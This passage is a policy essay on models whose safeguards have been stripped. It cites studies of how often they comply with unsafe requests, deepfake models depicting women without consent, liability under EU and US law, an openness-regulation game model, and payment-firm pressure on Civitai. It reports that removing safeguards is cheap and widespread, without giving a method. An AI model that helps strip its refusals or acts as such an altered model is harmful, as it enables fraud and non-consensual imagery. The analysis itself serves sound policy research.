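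Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80% of them on average, while unaltered models complied with 19%. According to Garcia and colleagues, the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after someone released an easier tool for making them in November 2025.

These studies offer much less evidence about harm. Garcia and colleagues, who work at the AI security company 10a Labs, found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used altered models. They classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. They used a language model to classify the programs, and nobody checked its results against human judgments. A malicious program may also have no users. The deepfake figures are more troubling, because making a picture of a real person without her consent can be harmful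 in itself. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake models and found that 96% depicted women, with no sign that any had agreed. One of the women depicted on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Most people who alter models have nothing that a court or a market could take away. Sokhansanj concluded that most providers were individuals or small teams. They don't have to identify themselves, and he couldn't be sure who ran one prolific account even after tracing it to a probable name through a British company register. Of the accounts that altered language models, 61% had published only one, so they had no following to protect.

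They also earn very little. Civitai's users can tip one another, and tips for the 34,439 deepfake models totalled about $1,500, or roughly 4 cents per model. That is far too little to provide the continuing profit that keeps a seller careful in Klein and Leffler's theory. Victims could not recover much by suing either, because most of these people are presumably what Shavell called judgment proof.

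A few of those who alter models do run businesses, but concern for their reputation can encourage them to make models less safe. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid a well-known hobbyist to produce a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of the requests in a test of censorship. Customers choose Venice.ai partly because its models rarely refuse. A scandal about a dangerous answer might drive away some of such a company's business customers, but it would also advertise the product.

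The best-known companies associated with altered models did not alter them. Judging by the shares that Garcia and colleagues report, roughly two thirds of the altered versions are based on models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, all public companies. In principle, bad publicity about these versions could still hurt the original developers. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on one of Meta's early Llama models. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised and broke its rules, and within days it announced that American defence agencies could use Llama. The story spread widely and linked Meta to the military of a US rival, but Meta continued to publish model weights.

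### Who is legally responsible?

The EU's AI Act places most duties on a model's "provider", usually its developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider then answers only for the modification. For a model trained with $30 million worth of computing, the threshold would be $10 million. That is more than 2,000 times the $4,400 that the House committees gave as the price of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model.

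The Act has different rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A company that substantially modifies such a system takes over the provider's duties, as does one that adapts a general chatbot to screen applicants. Regulators can enforce this against an employer or a software firm, but they can hardly enforce it against an anonymous user.

The Act exempts developers of open-source models only from some documentation duties, and only if they don't charge for the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption therefore doesn't affect whether a victim can claim compensation.

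Victims may have a claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defect even if the victim can't prove carelessness. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the new version.

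The directive leaves a large gap for altered models, because it doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and most people who share altered models are hobbyists. The original developer can argue that its model wasn't defective when released. A victim could reply that a model is defective from the start if strangers can easily remove its safeguards, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

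The directive also leaves out much of the harm that people do with altered models. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses or invasions of privacy. Someone who sends their savings to a fraudster can't claim compensation under it, and a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake would have to show medically recognised damage to her mental health.

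The US Congress hasn't passed a general law on who answers for an altered model. State courts might reason from older cases about machinery. In 1980 New York's highest court ruled that the maker of a moulding machine wasn't liable for a worker's injured hand, because the employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. In 1998 the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of removing its guard.

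The older ruling favours AI developers, since somebody else removed the safeguard. The later one would require at most a warning, and a warning in a model's documentation would not protect a stranger who receives a threatening email. A court could also decide that publishing weights is unlike selling a grinder, because the developer knows that thousands of people will remove the safeguards and pass on the altered model.

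In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from altered versions, but the governor vetoed it. The law California adopted instead, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. They must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury.

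It isn't obvious that the original developer should pay for all the harm. Suppose a free model is worth $1 billion to its users and $50 million to its developer, while altered copies do $200 million of harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would withhold the model, and society would lose far more than it saved. A developer that paid for none of it would publish, but wouldn't spend $5 million on a precaution that prevented half the harm. A developer that had to pay for a tenth would still publish, and would take the precaution because it would cut the expected bill from $20 million to $10 million. Partial responsibility works best in this example, but no court could know these figures, so it would have to guess the developer's share.

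### Developers, specialists and the definition of "open"

Governments also influence how many people can alter a model when they decide which models qualify for an open-source exemption. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, studied this decision with game theory. A developer has a general model with performance a₀ and chooses its openness ω, from 0 (unreleased or closed) to 1 (everything public). A specialist, such as a medical software firm, then improves the model's performance to a₁. The two bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue, although the developer can collect less of that share the more it opens the model. The specialist's payoff is

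(1 − δ(1 − ω))·a₁ − (a₁ − a₀)²/ω − c·ω·a₁

The first term is the specialist's revenue, which grows as the model becomes more open. The second is the cost of improving the model. It rises steeply with the size of the improvement and falls with openness, because the specialist can work on the model more freely. The last term is the cost of running the model, with c as the cost per unit of performance. The specialist does best by choosing

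a₁ − a₀ = ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

When δ is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the specialist improves the model by 0.06 if openness is 0.2 and by 0.36, six times as much, if openness is 0.8.

The developer faces the opposite trade-off. Opening the model saves it hosting costs and earns it some reputation, but means giving up licence and subscription income. Without outside intervention, a developer with a very good model prefers to keep it closed. A developer with a weaker model may open it partly because it needs the specialist's improvements to attract customers.

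A regulator then sets a threshold of openness for models to count as open-source, and a penalty, p, for falling short. The penalty represents the cost of rules that open models escape. If the threshold is high but still worth meeting, the developer opens its model just enough to meet it, and the specialist puts in more effort as a result. Both can benefit if the model is weak, but if it is strong, the specialist gains at the developer's expense. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps its model closed and pays. The specialist then puts in almost no effort, so the rule leaves both poorer for no gain. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the developer may not release the model at all.

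In Qiu and colleagues' model, effort means work on performance, not safety, and there are no victims. They acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety risks. The access that helps a medical firm also helps someone who wants to remove safeguards, so a definition that persuades more developers to open their models will probably increase both uses.

In this game, reputation is only a reward for openness, which describes Meta after the LLaMA leak rather well. The AI Act's exemption for open models probably has a limited effect on the leading developers, since avoiding some paperwork is worth far less than the subscription revenue they would give up by releasing their models openly.

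### Can websites and payment firms fill the gap?

People who alter models usually want to share them, so they need websites, some of which need payment firms. The websites and payment firms have reputations to protect, even when their users don't. For example, Mastercard's rules let it refuse transactions that may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand.

Civitai is the best test of this pressure. Its rules had long banned sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the pictures advertising the model weren't explicit. The technology news site 404 Media had repeatedly reported that people used Civitai to make such images without consent, and the number of deepfake models kept growing. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024.

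Payment firms got a faster response. In 2025 their pressure led Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme content, stop people from earning money on content that showed real people, and make that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site still lost its card processor and would stop taking card payments on 23 May, so new customers could no longer buy memberships or the site's currency by card.

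Civitai then banned all models designed to depict real people. It cited new laws as well as payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. On 19 May Donald Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers images rather than models, so it didn't require Civitai to ban the models. The order of events suggests losing card payments mattered more, but the two pressures came too close together to separate their effects.

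Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their banned models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media found that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban therefore probably made most of these models harder to find, although nobody knows how many people kept private copies. Another site, Tensor.Art, might have been an alternative, but it "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July, again because of payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

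Hugging Face is harder to pressure this way, because sharing a model there is free and its paying customers are mostly businesses with ordinary uses for AI. Its rules already prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people in it, but Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 deepfake models there before the move from Civitai. Of the altered language models that Lin and colleagues identified, Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% as unsuitable for some audiences, and that mark is just a label on the model's page.

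A host that wanted to limit altered models could do more. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies that Garcia and colleagues counted, so removing a handful of accounts would affect far more copies than pursuing a thousand people who alter models. But one of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and copies of the models it had shared remain available elsewhere. Microsoft owns GitHub, where the 411 explicitly malicious programs were found. If that classification is roughly right, one of the world's most valuable public companies hosts hundreds of malicious programs with little damage to its reputation.

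App stores have a similar record with "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported in January 2026 that it had found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, even though both companies prohibit them. Both removed some of the apps after the group and journalists contacted them, much as Meta changed its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them. The group put the apps' lifetime revenue at $117 million. Even a 30% commission would have earned the two stores only about $35 million combined over several years, so neither company had much money at stake.

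Apple and Google were less willing to act against a large partner. During the Grok scandal that month, three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok from their stores until xAI had fixed the problem, but both apps stayed available. Authorities have also acted directly against the makers of nudify tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites in August 2024, and within a year about ten had gone offline or blocked Californian users. One company paid $100,000. A lawsuit can evidently shut down a website that depends on visitors and income, but someone can run an altered image model on a home computer without either.

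Payment firms also apply their power unevenly. 404 Media reported that Stripe, which bans much lawful sex work, was profiting from sales on AI sites that people used to make non-consensual pornography. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid lawful games with adult content under similar pressure from payment firms. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticised this as a threat to art. A card company that wants to protect its brand has a reason to avoid anything that might embarrass it, whether or not anyone was harmed. It doesn't have that reason to act when a fraudster uses a free language model, because no card payment connects the company to the crime.
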